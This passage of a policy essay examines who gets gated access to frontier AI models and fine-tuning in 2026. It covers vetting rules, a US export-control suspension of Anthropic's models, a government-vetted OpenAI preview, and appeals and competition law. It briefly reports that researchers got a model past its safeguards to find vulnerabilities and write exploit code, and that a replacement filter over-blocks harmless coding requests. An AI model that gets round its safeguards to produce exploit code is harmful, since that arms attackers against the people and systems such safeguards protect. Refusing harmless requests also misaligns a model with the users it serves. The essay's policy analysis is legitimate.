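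This is one applicant's account, and it concerns using a model rather than fine-tuning one. But Microsoft also tells customers who want to tune GPT-5 to contact their account team, so a company that can't get an account team presumably can't get an invitation to tune the model either. An applicant can't fix this by supplying a missing document, because Microsoft decides who gets an account team.

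Microsoft's decision to give a customer an account team is partly commercial and is weak evidence that the customer is honest. Microsoft could reasonably answer that it knows its managed customers better, and that removing guardrails for the wrong customer does more damage than selling that customer ordinary access. But while Microsoft accepts no new managed customers, the rule favours companies that arrived earlier, as OpenAI's cut-offs for fine-tuning did. Microsoft could stay cautious and still consider newcomers by accepting other evidence, as Anthropic does when it asks small security firms for certified staff and client references.

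Even a fair application process burdens small companies more. If an application takes 40 hours, a company of four spends a quarter of its working week on it, while a company of 4,000 spends about 0.025%. Price is also a barrier to the deepest forms of retraining, since Nova Forge alone costs $100,000 a year.

Subsidies can help with the cost. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* mentions a $1 billion programme, backed by OpenAI, to subsidise access for government agencies and essential-service providers with limited resources. That programme would not help a start-up like Bell's. A tier can also admit more people. Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* contrasts Anthropic, which limited Mythos to a few companies, with OpenAI, which opened its security programme to thousands of verified developers. Both companies' programmes cover using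 models rather than fine-tuning them.

### Customers of the wrong nationality

Anthropic already refused companies with majority owners in the countries it bars. In June 2026, the US government imposed a much broader restriction on Anthropic.

On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird, notes that the order disclaims any authority to require licences or pre-approval for AI models. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to restrict two models.

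Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners on 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a later order to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they used the models, so it switched both off for everyone.

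The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws. It had an interest in saying so, but some outside experts agreed. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, quotes Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models didn't already pose.

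The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Anthropic first agreed to security commitments. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It also added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. A group of government-approved US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, while the foreign partners had to wait longer.

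A similar order against a model that customers can fine-tune would probably force the same general shutdown. Checking the identity of the person who opened the account reveals little about their colleagues' nationalities, and nothing about the borrowers or patients who use the finished product. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need such controls.

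Customers with tuned models would also find it harder to recover from losing access. Anthropic's other models kept working in June, so someone using Fable 5 could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 the same day. A company that lost its tuned model would have to find another tunable model, then train and test it before restoring its service.

### Twenty approved customers

Axios reported in *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) that US agencies that wanted OpenAI's cyber model in April 2026 had to go through the same vetting as commercial customers. Two months later, the US government was helping to decide who could be an OpenAI customer.

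Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group at first. OpenAI started on 26 June with roughly 20 customers, which it did not name. Bedrock was one way to access the model, according to Quartz (2026).

It isn't clear who chose the partners. The Information quoted a memo in which Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. In July a White House official denied giving approvals for private companies' releases, according to a CNBC report republished by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). All three statements may be true, because approving a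 customer isn't the same as approving a release. But a company left off the list would not know whether to complain to OpenAI or to the White House.

OpenAI argued that this arrangement should not become the long-term default, because it kept the tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. The company accepted the limit as the best way to reach a general release within weeks.

The government then made the arrangement more permanent but not much clearer. Officials finalised a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models in August but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) found that the companies that had read the rules were the big ones, and that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.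 That month, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described companies competing to join a "trusted partner" programme for access before public release.

The framework still leaves shut-out customers an alternative. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that it would not cover lower-cost open models. Anyone can retrain a model they have downloaded.

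All this concerned the use of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's private beta for fine-tuning GPT-5 was also small, but the company itself chose the participants. A government that wants a say in who may use a model has an even stronger reason to want a say in who may retrain it, though there seems to be no public report of officials asking for one.

### Access settled by a few people

Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, argues in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026) that these events are part of a wider shift. Officials and developers increasingly treat access to frontier models as a national security matter. A narrow group then decides who may use them, on terms that others cannot see. She expects three consequences:

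- **Fragmentation:** each developer sets its own tiers, without shared criteria or a remedy for those it leaves out.
- **Exclusion:** people outside the United States learn that they can lose a model overnight, so their governments turn to home-grown or open models, including Chinese ones.
- **Capture:** a developer that negotiates alone with a government has little power to refuse what it asks.

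Anthropic's experience in June fits the last of these well. The evidence on exclusion is weaker, because countries were building their own models before the suspension and had other reasons to do so. Hurel does not object to tiers themselves. She compares the US order, which relies on a classified threshold, with the EU's AI Act, under which the legal basis for officials to demand access to a model is public.

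Supporters of staged access reply that it lets defenders act first. OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 588 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and that it sent 304 critical findings to software maintainers with proposed fixes. If the company's figures are right, people who will never have access to the model are safer because defenders got it before attackers did. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* makes a similar argument about the government, which could use a private head start to prepare its defences.

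That argument works less well for fine-tuning. A lender that tunes a support assistant before its rivals doesn't make anyone else safer. A better argument for a vetted tier is that the alternative may be no access at all. Organisations new to fine-tuning already can't fine-tune on OpenAI's public platform. A vetted tier can also widen access. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, and because trusted partners could get Mythos 5, Anthropic could offer everyone else Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards.

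A head start for selected customers should also be temporary. OpenAI never opened its GPT-5 fine-tuning beta to more customers, so by the time it removes GPT-5 from its API, some participants may have had a tuned model for more than a year while their competitors could use only the standard one.

### Researchers and outside testers

Much of what the public knows about the risks of fine-tuning comes from people who used ordinary accounts, such as Qi and colleagues. Small open models are not always a substitute, since experiments on them would probably not have revealed emergent misalignment.

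A careful use-case review might refuse a researcher who wants to train a model on poisonous recipes, because a poisoner would submit the same file. The difference is what happens to the model afterwards. A provider could therefore let approved researchers train on harmful data inside a closed account, bar them from connecting the model to any product, and delete it at the end. The provider would also have to promise not to ban or sue researchers who keep to these terms, and to let them publish after a fixed period for it to repair the flaws they find. Without that last promise, a provider could use access to suppress embarrassing results.

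Anthropic has opened a programme for researchers to report ways around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The programme helps with the use of a model, but not with retraining one.

Official testers can lose access too. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models for the British government under voluntary agreements. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites earlier reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until a US review was complete. In October the Telegraph reported that the US had reversed this request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Britain's AI minister then confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models. A university group abroad has little reason to plan a two-year study around a hosted model if even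 a close ally's government laboratory depends on such decisions.

### The privacy cost of being checked

An identity check intrudes on a person's privacy even when the customer is a company. In a large firm, one employee can volunteer, but a founder of a two-person start-up may have to hand over a passport and a picture of their face to continue ordinary work. Neither is easy to replace after a leak.

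Requiring identity documents seems fair for retraining a powerful model, but less so for ordinary use. Providers can reduce the loss of privacy by keeping the result of the check and deleting the documents after a short, published period. They could also let a bank, university or government identity service confirm the person's identity, so that the provider never sees the passport.

Conditions on data can be a greater burden than the identity check. The 30-day storage rule for Claude Fable was a problem for law firms and others with confidential data. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports that Anthropic developed its compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with more than 100 customers. If the software finds a possible attack in a customer's stored records, the customer sees the details and Anthropic gets only an alert.

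Hosted fine-tuning can't fully copy this, because the provider must process the training file to train the model. The most the provider can offer is to limit who may read the file.

### Reasons, deadlines and appeals

The cases from 2026 differ greatly in scale, but the people affected had few ways to challenge the decision.

| Who was left out | Who decided | Reason given | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
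| Bell's start-up | Microsoft | "Unmanaged" | No solution in the forum thread |
| All users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department, though Anthropic extended the ban to everyone | National security, without details | The department lifted the controls after 18 days |
| Companies outside the GPT-5.6 preview | OpenAI and the US government | Security testing | They had to wait for the general release |
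| The UK's AI Security Institute | Reportedly the White House | A US review had to come first | The US reportedly reversed its request |

Anthropic and the British government had officials they could negotiate with. Bell had a web form and a public forum.

Published criteria would help small applicants most, because they could check their eligibility before spending a year on a product. Providers worry that dishonest applicants would learn from published criteria what to fake. This justifies keeping the warning signs of fraud confidential, but not the eligibility rules. Telling a start-up that it needs an account team doesn't help anyone commit fraud. Likewise, a provider can tell a refused applicant that it lacks a document or falls outside the programme, and withhold the reason only when it suspects a lie.

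Deadlines matter because a provider can effectively refuse applicants by not responding. Anthropic's targets of two days and two weeks for its cyber tiers are a start. If the provider misses a deadline, the case could go to a more senior reviewer. Automatic approval would be risky, since an abuser could try to overload the reviewers so that they miss the deadline.

An appeal should go to somebody who didn't make the first decision and doesn't earn a commission from the customer. If appeals overturn 30 refusals in 100, the provider learns that its first review is poor, which it couldn't learn from the refusals alone. Appeals take staff time, but only refused applicants can use them, and many will give up instead.

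An independent body could vet applicants on behalf of several providers. A small company would prove its identity and purpose only once, and providers could not use the process to favour their best customers. Hurel lists several groups that might develop shared standards, including the Frontier Model Forum and RUSI's task force on secure access. The Forum's members are developers, so it would have a conflict of interest when vetting a company that competes with them. Like a shared list of refused customers, a shared body would pass its mistakes on to every provider that relied on it, so it would need a strong appeals process from the start.

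### When the customer is also a competitor

A developer can use safety checks to exclude a rival or to learn about its business. Companies disclose their plans in a use-case review, and a fine-tuning job reveals their best data and how they measure success. OpenAI sells Codex, a coding agent, and two participants in its tuning programme, Cognition and Cosine, also make coding agents. So OpenAI has been willing to serve competitors, but it has also seen how they train their products. It has also invested in Harvey, a legal AI company, and other companies in that field might wonder how OpenAI would treat their applications.

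Developers have reason to be wary of competitors, as the campaigns to copy Claude showed. If they keep applications, training files and graders away from their product teams, and have an outsider check that they do, they can protect themselves without giving those teams an advantage.

Competition law could prohibit some of the worst behaviour. In the United States, even a monopolist may generally choose its customers, with narrow exceptions such as ending a profitable arrangement to harm a rival. EU law is stricter with dominant companies. In a 2025 case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps in cars, the EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant company can break the law by refusing access to a platform it built for others to use, even if rivals could manage without it. The court accepted that a real security risk could justify a refusal. That reasoning might apply to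 a fine-tuning service sold to the public, in which case a dominant provider would need evidence to refuse a customer on safety grounds.

The refused company would first have to show that the provider is dominant. That would be difficult while several companies sell strong models and others give theirs away. Dominance might be easier to show in a narrower market, such as fine-tuning of frontier reasoning models, where customers have very few choices.

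Agreements between providers are more exposed to legal challenge. If the leading developers shared a list of refused customers, a company on it could argue that they had organised a boycott. In 1985 the US Supreme Court ruled that a buying cooperative's expulsion of a retailer without a hearing was not automatically illegal unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that competitors needed. The leading developers together might meet that test. A list limited to customers proven to have made false statements, with a right of appeal, would be much easier to defend than one based on suspicion.

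A company that obeys a binding government order, as Anthropic did in June, would probably have a good defence against such a claim. OpenAI acted on a government request, which gives weaker protection.

Most of the people and organizations in this section could not use competition law, because university researchers, charities and foreign laboratories that test models don't compete with the developer. Even a company with a strong case might wait years for a judgment, and the model could be retired by then. OpenAI retired o4-mini about 18 months after releasing it.
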